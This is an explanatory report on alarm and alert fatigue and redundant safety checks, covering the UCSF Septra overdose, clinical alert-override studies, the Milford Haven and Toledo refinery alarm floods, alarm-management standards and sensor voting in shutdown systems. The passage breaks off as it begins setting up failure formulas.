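Most research on alarm remedies measures the number of alarms or how nurses say they feel. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, found 13 eligible publications from 2019 to 2025, five of which were reviews. Some interventions reduced noise or false alarms, but there was little direct evidence that any improved patient safety, and none that combined interventions worked better than single ones. Newer studies have not yet provided that evidence. Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026), in *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, compared the alarm management and fatigue of 62 nurses who received a reminder with those of 53 who did not. *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (2026) randomized hospital wards, but staff responses to alarms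 could not be recorded as planned because the staff's notes were not accurate or timely enough.

One recent trial did measure the harm that the alarms are meant to prevent, in this case falls. Hospitals put pressure pads on beds and chairs to sound an alarm when a patient at risk of falling gets up. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, had 18 Melbourne wards reduce or stop their use of these alarms, and randomised when and how far each ward did so. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted that the alarms would have to prevent two falls per 1,000 occupied bed days to be worth their cost and disturbance.

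Over 157,037 bed-days, wards that cut back on alarms had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed-days than under usual use, and wards that aimed to stop using them had 0.90 more. Neither difference was statistically significant. The upper confidence limit for cutting back was 2.00, just inside the committee's threshold, so Pu and colleagues could conclude that fewer alarms were acceptably safe. The limit for stopping was 3.68, so it remains uncertain whether stopping is acceptably safe. Patients on the wards that aimed to stop did report that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

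Staff could still use an alarm if they judged it essential, and the wards assigned to stop using alarms had none in use in only 29 of 45 monthly counts. The trial was therefore more a test of using far fewer alarms than of using none. Falls, which bed alarms are meant to prevent, are also fairly common. Arrests that staff notice late because the monitor's alarm was delayed too long, or because nobody believed it, are much rarer, and a trial large enough to count them would need many more patients than these 18 wards could supply.

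## A 38-fold drug overdose that passed every check

The guards on a bedside monitor all run at the same time, but those on a hospital prescription act one after another: the doctor's ordering software, the pharmacist who approves the order, the machine that picks the pills, and the nurse who scans the pills and gives them to the patient. In 2013, an order for 38½ times the intended dose of an antibiotic passed all of them at UCSF's children's hospital.

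The patient, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disorder that causes repeated infections, had come in for a colonoscopy. His usual dose of the antibiotic Septra was one pill twice a day. That evening a nurse gave him 38½ pills, and he swallowed them all. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) recounts that he later became anxious, slightly confused and numb all over, then had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

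Most of the public detail about the case comes from Robert Wachter, then chief of hospital medicine at UCSF, who interviewed the staff involved and built his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015) around it. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), he said that if the error could happen there, with the best computer system money can buy, it could happen anywhere. Wachter was a senior doctor at the hospital that made the mistake, but he still criticized it. He also believes that computers have made care safer overall, so he had little reason to exaggerate their part in the error.

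### How one pill became 38½

Doctors often prescribe for children by body weight, so the order form accepted doses in either milligrams or milligrams per kilogram. According to *Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015), the pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to change the dose in her first order to 160 mg, the amount in one pill. She typed 160, meaning milligrams, but the form had kept the unit from the first order, so the software treated the entry as 160 mg for every kilogram the boy weighed.

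Since 38½ pills of 160 mg contain 6,160 mg, the boy must have weighed about 38.5 kg. The number of times the right dose he received equaled his weight in kilograms, so the same slip would have given a 10 kg toddler ten times the right dose. The doctor made the slip during a routine change that the pharmacist, one of the guards, had asked for.

The software detected the overdose and showed the doctor an alert, which she dismissed. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on a US government patient-safety site, reports that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a chapter from the book, explains that the order then returned to the pharmacist because the hospital let no order go straight from a doctor to a nurse. He also got an alert and dismissed it. In an interview, Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare*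 (2015), Wachter said the pharmacist was working in a space the size of a camper van with three other pharmacists, while alerts kept coming up for other drugs.

Next the order went to a $7 million robot, which collected the pills. Wachter thinks that in earlier years a technician would have started pouring Septra out of a jar, stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Nobody had planned the technician's surprise as a safety check, which helps explain why nobody replaced it when the robot took over.

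The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering a ward she did not know. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) describes what she did. The dose seemed like a lot to her, and she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the bar code on the first pill, and the system confirmed that the dose was 39 pills (the order, rounded up). She wondered whether the boy was in a research program, then unwrapped the pills and gave them to him. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so the number may have seemed less strange to him than it should have.

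### Checking against the order and checking the order

Wachter counts five or six opportunities to catch the error after the doctor made it. They were not equivalent, because they tested different things.

| Step | What the step compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Order form | Nothing; it multiplied the number by the boy's weight | Turned 160 mg into 6,160 mg |
| Doctor's alert | The dose with a medical limit | Fired; the doctor dismissed it |
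| Pharmacist's alert | The dose with a medical limit | Fired; the pharmacist approved the order |
| Dispensing robot | The pills with the order | Supplied what the order called for |
| Bar-code scan | The pills with the order | Confirmed the drug and asked for 38 more pills |

The two alerts checked correctness by comparing the order with how much of the drug a patient can safely take. The robot and the scanner checked only consistency, meaning whether the pills matched the order, and did not check the order itself. Wachter says he had not realized until he analyzed this case that, at this stage, "the barcode's job is to defend the order".

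A scan checks for consistency with the order, so it will usually catch a nurse who picks up the wrong packet or takes the right one to the wrong patient. But if the order is wrong, the scan enforces the mistake. If the nurse had given the boy the correct dose of one pill, the scanner would have treated it as incomplete.

Suppose a hospital has four checks after the order form, each of which independently misses 10% of the errors it is meant to catch. The robot and the scanner miss every error in the order itself, however accurately they match pills to it. Only the two alerts can catch a wrong order, so one in 100 gets through, compared with one in 10,000 if all four checks could catch it. If the doctor and the pharmacist each dismiss nine alerts in ten without reading them, about 81% of wrong orders get through, even if the software detects every one.

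A fatal case elsewhere followed a similar course. *10-fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's hospitals, describes a woman who took digoxin, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. Her list of home medicines gave the dose as 0.0625 without a unit, and nobody checked it properly when staff drew up her hospital medication. By the time she moved to a rehabilitation facility, the dose on her record was ten times too high. The ordering system there did not accept milligrams, so the admitting doctor correctly converted the recorded dose to micrograms, which gave 625 instead of about 62.

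The pharmacist received a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and overrode it without calling the doctor, although the rules required a call. A nurse then copied 625 micrograms into the administration record. The conversion and the copying were both accurate, and neither could have revealed that the original figure was wrong. As with the Septra order, a person dismissed an alert that compared the dose with a medical limit.

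Replacing a person with a more accurate machine can therefore remove a safety check. A technician counts to 39 less reliably than a robot but may notice that 39 is an absurd dose. If a hospital wants to keep that check, it has to build it into another step, for example by having the dispensing software flag any single dose that fills half a cup.

### Reassurance from the other checks

The nurse told Wachter that she knew the order was odd, but the system around her kept signaling that it was right. She knew it could not have reached her without passing a doctor and a pharmacist, and she believed her scanner would settle the matter. O'Reilly's *The Nurse*, another chapter from the book, calls this automation bias: trusting a screen so much that one discounts other information, including one's own eyes and ears.

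In 2004 the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had studied accidents and near misses with nuclear weapons, argued that adding backups can make a system less safe. One reason he gave was that people may check less carefully when they know others are checking too, which he called social shirking. Engineers borrow the idea of redundancy from machines, where a second valve closes as firmly as it would alone, but a second guard at a gate might well pay less attention because of the first.

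Redundant checking can still help when each checker becomes considerably less careful, as long as they make their mistakes independently. Suppose one person working alone catches 90% of errors. Two people who are each that careful catch 99% between them. If each relaxes to 80%, together they still catch 96%. They do worse than the single careful person only if each falls below about 68%. With three people, that threshold is about 54%. Redundancy works much less well if each checker takes the others' approval as evidence, because then one person's mistake makes the next person's more likely.

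The nurse's case fits Sagan's argument best, although "shirking" is an unkind word for what she did. Nearly every order that a doctor and a pharmacist have both approved is correct, and a nurse who doubted them all would have little time for other work. Her mistake was to treat their approval as two careful judgments that the dose was right, when both had dismissed an alert that the dose was wrong. If her screen had shown those two dismissals, the same reasoning would have led her to question the dose.

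It is less clear whether the pharmacist's mistake fits Sagan's account. Mark Graban, who interviewed Wachter for the Lean Blog, recalled from the book that the pharmacist knew the doctor to be good and assumed the order was part of a new research protocol. Wachter agreed that it had been easy to rationalize the order at many points. If Graban's recollection is right, the pharmacist noticed the dose and explained it away by trusting the doctor, which is close to what Sagan describes. But Wachter's own explanation is that there were so many alerts that people stopped paying attention to them, in which case the pharmacist may not have read the alert and would have had nothing to explain away.

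The advice the doctor got from her colleagues seems enough to explain what she did. There is less reason to think she was relying on the pharmacist, though she was re-entering the order at his request and may have felt that he had already settled the dose.

The right remedy depends on why people dismiss alerts. If most alerts are worthless, the hospital should remove the worthless ones. If people dismiss alerts because they expect somebody else to check, showing fewer may not help much, and the hospital would do better to make one named person responsible for deciding whether an unusual dose is right. Both causes probably contributed at UCSF.

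### How often prescribers override alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. If a doctor and a pharmacist each overrode alerts at the lower rate, independently of each other, 24% of the orders that triggered an alert for both would go ahead unchanged. At the higher rate, 92% would. The override rates are averages over all kinds of alerts, most of them minor, and clinicians would hopefully override alerts about a 38-fold overdose less often.

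Doctors sometimes have good reason to override an alert, so a high override rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. A doctor may know, for example, that the patient has taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble. Reviewers have to check patients' records to find out how many overrides are justified, and few studies do this. In 2014 Karen Nanji and colleagues reported that prescribers in US outpatient clinics had overridden about 53% of drug alerts, and that reviewers considered about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The share considered appropriate ranged from 92% for allergy alerts to 12% for alerts about doses in patients with poor kidney function, so the average is not much use to a hospital deciding which alerts to keep.

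More recent work has not settled the question. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate, and only one said how it measured alert fatigue, which was by the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues also describe a study in which clinicians wrongly overrode drug-interaction alerts more often than any other kind, although these were not the alerts they overrode most often overall. General weariness would probably affect every kind of alert, so this pattern suggests that clinicians underrated one particular kind, perhaps because of how the software presented it. Cutting the number of alerts might do little about that.

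To find out what drives the response, Ancker and colleagues analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York. The records contained 326,203 drug alerts, all about interactions or allergies, and 1,266,325 clinical reminders, such as a prompt to offer a flu vaccine. They left out other kinds of drug alert because clinicians overrode them so often.

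Even among the drug alerts that remained, clinicians accepted fewer than 1% (about 0.2% for doctors and 0.9% for nurse practitioners). These rates were so close to zero that the study could hardly detect anything that lowered them further. Its clearest findings therefore concern the reminders, of which the typical clinician accepted 19%.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. If we simplify by assuming that the reminders caused this whole difference and that it holds at every level, two reminders in a visit would produce 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, and three would produce 1.47 times as many. The total would start to fall at four, and six would produce about as many as one. The clinicians in the study received an average of 2.9 reminders per visit, which is around the peak.

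The study can't establish that the extra reminders caused the drop, because it compared clinicians with one another, and those who see more reminders may also have sicker patients and less time for each prompt. Clinicians who received more drug alerts accepted more reminders, which fits poorly with the idea that alerts of every kind use up the same attention. Workload, measured by patients or visits per year, made no difference. Ancker and colleagues also mention a large review and a later study that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

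Clinicians also accepted fewer reminders when more of them were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen them for the same patient that year. Acceptance was 10% lower for each additional five percentage points of repeats. About a quarter of the reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats. Acceptance of six new reminders did not decline steadily after their introduction, whereas in an earlier study of alerts inviting doctors to enroll patients in a clinical trial, the response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But six reminders is a small sample, and doctors may have more reason to keep acting on a vaccine prompt than on a request to recruit for research.

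Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record, because they had opened it to do something else. Some reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. A hospital that surveyed its staff about fatigue might therefore get reassuring answers from people its alerts no longer protect.

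### Removing alerts and filtering them

The obvious first step is to cut repeated alerts. Going by Ancker's figures, showing each drug alert only once a year for the same patient and clinician would reduce drug alerts by nearly a third, and the first warning about each hazard would still appear. But a repeat can matter when the patient's condition has changed, as when muting hid sepsis alerts just as they became useful.

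PSNet recommends going further by removing alerts of no clinical consequence, taking the patient's own test results into account, and letting only severe alerts interrupt the doctor. A US Department of Veterans Affairs program that followed these principles and trained primary care doctors to manage their alerts achieved what PSNet calls a small but meaningful reduction. Software makers have been reluctant to remove alerts because they fear being held liable if a patient is harmed without a warning. They have less to fear from an alert that nobody reads, so the law may encourage them to keep alerts that do no good.

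Machine learning could remove alerts without a committee reviewing each rule. In 2022 Siru Liu and colleagues at the University of Utah trained a model on more than three million medication alerts to predict which ones clinicians would ignore. They calculated that hiding those alerts would cut the total by about 54% while showing 99% of the alerts that clinicians had acted on.

That is a large reduction, but the 99% measures agreement with what clinicians did, and clinicians are sometimes wrong. At UCSF, the doctor and the pharmacist both dismissed the Septra alert. A model trained on their behavior would learn from those dismissals that similar alerts are safe to hide, and it would be more likely to suppress a type of alert the more carelessly people treated it. It would be better to train the model to predict whether an order was harmful, but that requires expert review of thousands of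 cases or records of what happened to the patients.

Research on filtering has not yet gone much beyond this stage. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that three approaches had each proved feasible at single sites: ranking alerts by severity, requiring explanations for overriding the most serious ones, and using models that learn each prescriber's habits. Feasibility usually means that the software ran and the number of alerts fell, which is weak evidence of whether more wrong prescriptions reached patients.

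The system could have treated the Septra order differently without learning or much pruning. Wachter compares the order to a road sign giving the speed limit as 2,500 miles an hour. A rule that blocked any dose more than ten times the usual maximum until a second person confirmed it by phone would rarely block a legitimate order, and research protocols that need such doses could be registered in advance. The rule would not catch threefold and fourfold overdoses, which are presumably far more common and would still depend on ordinary alerts.

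To choose limits for the ordinary alerts, a hospital needs to know which overdoses patients received and how those patients fared. PSNet summarizes a study that used software to search prescribing alerts and records of the doses given for antibiotic overdoses. Many of the overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms. The investigators used the results to refine the alert system, which eliminated some of the useless alerts.

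## The alarm flood at the Milford Haven refinery

In an alarm flood, control room operators get alarms faster than they can read them. The best-known case ended in an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published its investigation in 1997, and much of how refineries now manage alarms comes from that investigation.

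### From the storm to the explosion

On that Sunday morning, lightning started a fire on the unit that supplied the refinery's cracking plant. Staff then shut down every unit of the cracking plant except the fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. They spent about five hours trying to keep it running. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists this among the failures, because they should have shut the cracker down.

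The storm had upset the flow of liquids through the cracker. One vessel's outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept sending liquid in, but none could leave by the normal route. Once the vessel was full, liquid escaped through the pressure relief system towards the flare, the tall burner that disposes of a refinery's unwanted gas. A knock-out drum in front of the flare catches liquid so that only gas reaches the flare. The drum also filled, liquid entered its outlet pipe, and the pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon liquid and vapor escaped and exploded after reaching an ignition source about 110 meters away.

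Nobody died, but the repairs cost about £48 million, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a guide by a former HSE inspector. The fires burned until Tuesday evening. The explosion had disabled the flare, so letting the fuel burn off was the safest option.

Besides the alarms, HSE blamed poor maintenance, a plant modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and control-room graphics that gave no overview of the process. An operator looking at the valve on the screen had good reason to think that liquid was leaving the vessel. Comparing the flow in with the flow out would have shown that it wasn't, but somebody needed time to think of making that comparison.

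### What the operators could see

For several hours after the lightning strike, alarms came in at an estimated rate of more than one every two or three seconds. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognize, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) gives the period as 10.7 minutes, or one alarm every 2.3 seconds.

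Suppose an alarm list has five pages of 20 alarms each, and new alarms push older ones down the list. At one alarm every 2.3 seconds, a new alarm would leave the first page after about 47 seconds and the last page in less than four minutes, unless the operators cleared others in the meantime. An operator who spent five minutes on one problem would return to an entirely different list.

Alarm priorities are supposed to help during a flood, but most of the control system's 2,040 configured alarms were set to "high" priority, even though many only gave information. The display did not distinguish the safety-critical alarms from the rest. Sorting the list by priority would therefore have left most of the flood in place.

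The hours before the often-quoted 275 alarms probably mattered more than the alarms themselves. Several operators failed to notice liquid building up in the knock-out drum during that time, when stopping the feed would still have prevented the explosion. By the last 11 minutes, they had little time left to work out where the liquid was going.

### A hazard left to the operators

The pumps kept sending liquid into the blocked vessel until the release, so no automatic guard stopped the feed in time. If none of the automatic guards checked for this hazard, the refinery had a coverage gap that testing each guard against its own specification would not have revealed.

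That left the operators as the last protection against an overfilled flare drum, and they depended on an alarm list they could not keep up with. HSE recommended that refineries make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish, limit the number of alarms to what an operator can monitor, and not rely on someone's response to a control-system alarm for a plant's ultimate safety.

Safety analysts often count on operators to respond to alarms, and commonly assume that an operator fails to respond one time in ten. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, says this figure has no real justification. Even if it is right on a quiet day, it is wrong for every alarm at once in a flood. The same operator answers all the alarms and is therefore a common cause of failure for them. An operator who is too busy for one alarm is probably too busy for the next, so two alarms are likely to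 fail together more often than the one time in 100 an analyst would expect if they were separate protections.

### Why one fault sets off so many correct alarms

An alarm flood can consist entirely of correct alarms, unlike the mostly false alarms from the monitors in the UCSF intensive care units. Pipes and automatic controls connect the parts of a refinery or power station, so a disturbance in one part soon reaches its neighbors. Each part has its own alarm limits, so a single disturbance can set off many alarms, all of them correct. The formula for independent guards applies to guards that err separately, so it can't be used for alarms that all respond correctly to the same event.

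Wang and colleagues followed one such event second by second at a coal-fired power station in Shandong, China. At 23:36:07 on 24 January 2014, an alarm went off for high steam pressure. The operators adjusted the coal feed in the wrong direction, so the pressure kept rising and the water level in the boiler drum fell. When they realized their mistake, they shut down two of the mills that grind the coal. The pressure then dropped sharply and the water level shot up. At 23:49:13 the water level reached a limit that triggered an automatic shutdown of the whole unit.

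Eighty different alarms had gone off in those 13 minutes. Some were redundant, such as three for the same high temperature. Others came from the operators' attempts to regain control, because switching a control loop to manual set off an alarm. But the main alarms were for real departures from normal in steam pressure, water level and flow. Unlike at Milford Haven, an automatic shutdown acted in time, so the operators' mistake led only to the loss of a night's production.

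The order of the alarms does not reliably show where the trouble began. An alarm with a tight limit on a fast-changing measurement can go off before the one nearest the fault. In the Shandong case, though, the first alarm happened to be a good clue.

By a widely used definition, an alarm flood starts when there are ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five per ten minutes. Wang and colleagues also counted every alarm at the same unit in March 2014. The average was 119 per ten minutes, and even the quietest ten minutes had 19, so by that definition the unit spent the entire month in a single flood. Most of this was presumably noise, since the count includes repeats of the same alarm. In one hour, a temperature reading that hovered around its limit produced 105 alarms, none longer than two seconds. Engineers call this chattering, and one analysis of 75 alarm systems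 attributed over 70% of alarms to it on average.

Plants have more alarms than they used to because adding one now costs almost nothing. Each alarm on an old control panel needed its own hardware, so designers chose perhaps 30 to 50 for a process unit and had to justify them. On a computer, an engineer just types in a limit. Wang and colleagues cite one plant that went from 150 alarms to 14,000 when it switched to computer control. They also cite an estimate that a typical operator was responsible for fewer than 100 alarms in 1960 and about 4,000 in 2000.

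### Fifteen more plants

After the explosion, HSE paid for a survey of how other companies managed their alarms. *Alarm management in the chemical and power industries* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1997) described the survey while it was still under way, and HSE published the full results the next year. Bransby and Jenkinson visited 15 sites, including oil refineries, chemical plants and power stations, and surveyed 96 control-room operators. They concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread and that companies could prevent them.

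In normal operation, the 15 plants averaged between 2 and 33 alarms per ten minutes. During upsets, the peaks ranged from 72 to 625. The rate in Milford Haven's last minutes, about 257 per ten minutes, is well within that range. Most of these figures are for a whole plant rather than one operator, so each person's load was lower wherever several people shared the work.

If other plants regularly had alarm floods as bad as this one and did not explode, the flood alone does not explain the accident. At Milford Haven, it coincided with a misleading valve signal, a decision to keep running and pumps that did not stop automatically. A flood takes away the operators' chance of noticing such a combination in time.

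Bransby and Jenkinson also pointed out that companies install alarm systems "to make things happen inside the operator's head", a purpose engineers tend to overlook. A system can detect every fault and display it correctly but still fail to achieve that purpose.

### Targets, and what an average leaves out

In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, turned much of the survey into a guide, EEMUA 191. HSE wrote a foreword to it, and its inspectors may ask companies to show that they follow the guide or something equally effective. The main American standard, ISA-18.2 from the International Society of Automation, appeared ten years later.

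Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* lists targets for alarm rates. EEMUA's 1999 guide recommended fewer than one alarm per ten minutes in steady operation, and rated two per ten minutes as manageable and five as probably excessive. For the first ten minutes after an upset, it rated fewer than ten alarms as manageable and more than 20 as hard to cope with. ISA-18.2 sets similar targets of one or two alarms per ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in any ten-minute period. The alarm rate at Milford Haven was over 25 times the target for an upset.

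More than two decades after EEMUA published its guide, operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, faced an alarm flood of about the same size. On 20 September 2022, after almost a day of disturbances in several units, liquid naphtha overflowed into a drum meant for fuel gas. Workers had no procedure for liquid in that drum and released the naphtha to the ground. Its vapor caught fire and killed two brothers who worked there. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, counted more than 3,700 alarms in the 12 hours before the fire (*U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*). It found that the alarms overwhelmed and distracted the operators, who responded to critical ones late or wrongly. The alarms peaked at 281 in ten minutes, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists.

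A monthly average can hide a day like that almost completely. A 30-day month has 4,320 ten-minute periods. If the refinery had had no other alarms that month, the 3,700 alarms from the disaster would have averaged 0.86 per ten minutes, which meets EEMUA's target for steady operation. A real plant has other alarms too, but the disaster would still add less than one alarm per ten minutes to the monthly average.

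The Chemical Safety Board therefore asked the International Society of Automation to add targets to ISA-18.2 for the number of alarm floods and for each flood's duration, alarm count and peak alarm rate. The board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) records that the society had agreed and supplied a timetable, but the change was still outstanding in May 2025. The refinery, under a new operator, has already adopted EEMUA's guidance on floods. In closing a separate recommendation, the board noted that the refinery now measures floods daily and reviews each console that exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

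### Making each alarm earn its place

To reach the targets, companies review their alarms one by one, a process called alarm rationalization. A team of operators, process engineers and safety staff asks what each alarm is for, how the operator should respond, how much time the operator has and what happens if nobody responds. HSE advises that every alarm should have a defined response and leave enough time to carry it out. If the team can't name a response, the signal should not be an alarm, though it may belong on a screen or in a log. Wang and colleagues cite a report that such reviews removed over half of the alarms at some sites with more than 15,000 configured.

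The team also assigns priorities. Common guidance is to make about 5% of alarms high priority, 15% medium and 80% low. If the 275 alarms at Milford Haven had followed that split, about 14 would have been high priority, or one every 46 seconds. Two operators could perhaps have dealt with those. It would still have been a flood by the usual definition, so good priorities can at best help operators get through a flood.

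Operators agree less about which alarms are useful than the procedure suggests. Atkinson had qualified operators at a British plant run through scripted faults on a realistic simulator and rate each alarm with a questionnaire from EEMUA's guide. They could say that the alarm needed action or a check, that they only noted it, or that it was of little use or a nuisance. One group of 13 rated 28 alarms and another of six rated 23. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the first group scored 0.175 and the second 0.196. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 before drawing tentative conclusions.

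For one alarm in the first exercise, five operators said it needed action, three said it needed a check, four said they only noted it, and one called it a nuisance. All had seen it at the same point in the same sequence of faults. The low agreement scores may exaggerate the disagreement, because nearly everyone rated some alarms as needing action and this kind of measure gives little weight to agreement on the most common answer. Still, a review team that asks one experienced operator which alarms to keep may get a rather personal list. Asking what the response to each alarm is, and what happens without it, at least gives the team answers it can check.

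### What the programs have achieved

In 2024, Al-Mutairi, Isac and colleagues at Kuwait's national refining company described the largest recent reduction, at the Mina Abdullah refinery. An expansion there had added 33 units and 200,000 alarm points. After it started up, the five operators of one subsystem each received more than 450 alarms an hour. The company put all the alarms in a single database, compared the intended settings with those in the control system, and held review workshops. Alarm counts fell more than 30-fold. If that applies to the same subsystem, each operator would now get no more than about 15 an hour.

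Irving Oil's results were more modest and probably more typical. Automation World's *35 Percent Reduction in Alarms at an Oil Refinery* reports that a team reviewed over 4,000 tags (points in the control system) in seven weeks. Configured alarms fell by 35%, and the average daily alarm rate in two units fell by 45%.

The table shows the measured rates beside the targets. The Kuwaiti figures are per operator, but the other measurements are for a plant, unit or control room.

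| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| EEMUA target, steady operation | Fewer than 1 |
| EEMUA target, first ten minutes of an upset | Fewer than 10 |
| Bransby and Jenkinson's 15 plants, normal operation | 2 to 33 |
| The same plants, peaks during upsets | 72 to 625 |
| Milford Haven, last 11 minutes | About 257 |
| Shandong power unit, average for March 2014 | 119 |
| Toledo, average over 12 hours | About 51 |
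| Toledo, peak | 281 |
| Kuwaiti subsystem before review | More than 75 |
| Kuwaiti subsystem after review | About 2.5 |

Companies report their own successes, so some failures probably went unreported. The 33 Kuwaiti units were also new, and some of their alarms might have subsided as the units settled into operation, even without a review.

A more serious problem is that the easiest way to lower an average alarm rate is to fix chattering alarms. A short delay before the alarm sounds, or a gap between the level that starts it and the level that clears it, would have removed nearly all of the 105 temperature alarms in that hour at Shandong. Such fixes are worth making because they should reduce alarm fatigue, but they would not help when 80 different, mostly correct alarms sound in 13 minutes. The Kuwaiti and Irving figures don't include the change in the peak alarm rate during an upset,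 and neither company reports whether its operators now handle upsets better.

### Hiding alarms according to the state of the plant

Rationalization can't do much about a flood of correct alarms, because each of them may be necessary on an ordinary day. For example, a low-flow alarm on a pump is useful only while the pump is supposed to be running. Engineers therefore also use suppression, which hides an alarm temporarily without deleting it. The IChemE Safety Centre, part of the Institution of Chemical Engineers, distinguishes between shelving, where an operator temporarily sets an alarm aside; suppression by design, where logic in the control system hides it under defined conditions; and taking an alarm out of service, usually for maintenance.

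Suppression by design is the kind that could shrink an alarm flood. Wang and colleagues give an example from a pump that feeds water to the boiler at Shandong. When the boiler's water level dropped, the controls increased the flow past its fixed upper limit, which set off an alarm even though the pump was working as it should. Later the pump shut down, and the flow fell to zero and set off the low-flow alarm. A limit that moved with the current drawn by the pump would have prevented the first alarm, and a rule that hid the low-flow alarm while the pump was off would have prevented the second. Researchers have taken this further in a nuclear plant simulator, with an alarm system that changes what it shows according to which of 19 states the process is in.

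Such a rule can also hide the alarm that matters. If the pump stops by itself when the boiler needs water, hiding the low-flow alarm is safe only if another alarm reports the stop. The designers have to check that every fault that could lead to the suppressed state still leaves at least one alarm. They also can't keep only the first alarm and hide the rest as consequences, since the first may not be the closest to the fault.

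The rule also depends on the plant's state, which is determined from the same instruments as everything else. At Milford Haven, one of their signals showed a shut valve as open. Levels in a cracking unit swing a lot during a restart, so a designer might reasonably have hidden some level alarms in that state. Operators would have had fewer alarms to deal with that morning, but the rule might have hidden the warning about the one vessel that was steadily filling.

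Suppressing alarms may also remove information that operators use, because an experienced operator may recognize a fault from the pattern of its alarms. A control system can partly address this problem by keeping the suppressed alarms in a list that operators can open.

An alarm review meant only to remove alarms will not find the ones a plant lacks. According to ISA's *From alarm floods to highly protected status*, the chemical company Solvay looked for missing alarms as well as discussing existing ones. At Milford Haven, looking for missing alarms would have meant asking what would warn the operators, or stop the feed, if a vessel kept filling behind a valve that the screen showed as open.

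## Industrial shutdown systems that vote among sensors

No automatic guard stopped the feed pumps at Milford Haven before the release. Process plants usually install such a guard where an accident would be severe. It is called a safety instrumented function, and it shuts equipment down without operator action. It consists of sensors, a computer called a logic solver, and valves or switches that carry out the shutdown. The main standard for these functions is IEC 61511, which adapts the more general IEC 61508 to the process industries.

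A shutdown function can keep a vessel from bursting: when the pressure reaches a limit, it closes a valve and stops the feed. The guards are pressure transmitters, and the plant can fit one, two or three of them. If there is more than one, engineers must choose how many have to indicate high pressure before the valve closes. They write this rule as MooN, for "M out of N". Under 1oo2, either of two transmitters can shut the vessel down. Under 2oo2, both must indicate high pressure, and under 2oo3, any two of three are enough. A single transmitter is 1oo1.

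### Dangerous failures and safe failures

A transmitter has failed dangerously if it would not report high pressure when the pressure is high, for example because dirt has blocked the tube that connects it to the vessel. It has failed safely if it reports high pressure when the pressure isn't high. If enough transmitters fail this way to satisfy the voting rule, the plant shuts down unnecessarily (a spurious trip). This kind of failure is called safe only because the vessel can't burst once the feed has stopped.

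A spurious trip is obvious at once, but a dangerous failure can stay hidden for months, because a transmitter stuck at a normal reading looks like one that works. Technicians therefore run a proof test at fixed intervals to check that the function would act. Modern transmitters also detect and report some of their own dangerous faults. The formulas below count only the undetected ones.

Engineers measure safety by the probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the safety function doesn't work when it is needed, which is the miss rate of the set of guards. IEC 61508 sorts functions into safety integrity levels (SILs) by their PFD: SIL 1 covers 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 covers 0.01 to 0.001, and SIL 3 covers 0.001 to 0.0001. Engineers measure false alarms by the spurious trip rate. Ye (2020) points out in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* that IEC 61511 requires a maximum spurious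 trip rate for every function but gives no formula for calculating it, and that safety engineers preoccupied with the PFD often ignore the requirement.

### One, two or three transmitters

Let D be the number of undetected dangerous failures per transmitter per year, S the number of safe failures per transmitter per year, T the time between proof tests, and R the time to repair a transmitter that has failed safely. Suppose for now that transmitters fail independently.

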